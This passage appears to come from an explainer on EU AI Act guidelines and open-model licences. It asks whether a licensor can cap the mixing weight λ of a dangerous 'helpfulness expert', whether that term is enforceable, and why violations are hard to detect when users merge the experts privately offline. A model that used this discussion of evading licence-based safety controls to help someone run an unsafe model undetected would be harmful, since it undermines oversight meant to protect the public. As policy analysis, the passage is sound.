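The guidelines do allow a licensor to restrict use in areas where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on using any mixture to develop weapons fits this description well, but a cap on λ fits it less well because many people could use a mixture above the cap for harmless purposes. The designer could argue that the cap is proportionate because the helpfulness expert is dangerous by itself, but that danger is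 also a good reason not to publish the expert. The allowance for safety terms isn't entirely clear either, since under another passage a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms.

Losing the exemption wouldn't invalidate the licence. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so they don't determine whether a court would enforce a cap on λ against a user. That depends on questions of other law, such as whether copyright protects a model's parameters and whether the user agreed to a contract. If copyright didn't apply, the designer might have no claim against someone who got the files from a third party and never accepted any terms.

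Even a valid licence term is of little use if the designer can't detect violations. A user can merge the experts offline, and the merged file need not record λ. If the user publishes the mixture, the designer could calculate λ by comparing its parameters with the experts', unless further changes have obscured it. If the user instead runs the helpfulness expert privately, the designer has no published model to compare. The designer would probably learn of the violation only if the user caused visible harm, and a licence claim would then come too late to prevent it.

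Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require providers to take safety measures, order them to recall a model from the market, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. If people have already downloaded a helpfulness expert, a recall order could only stop the provider from distributing more copies.
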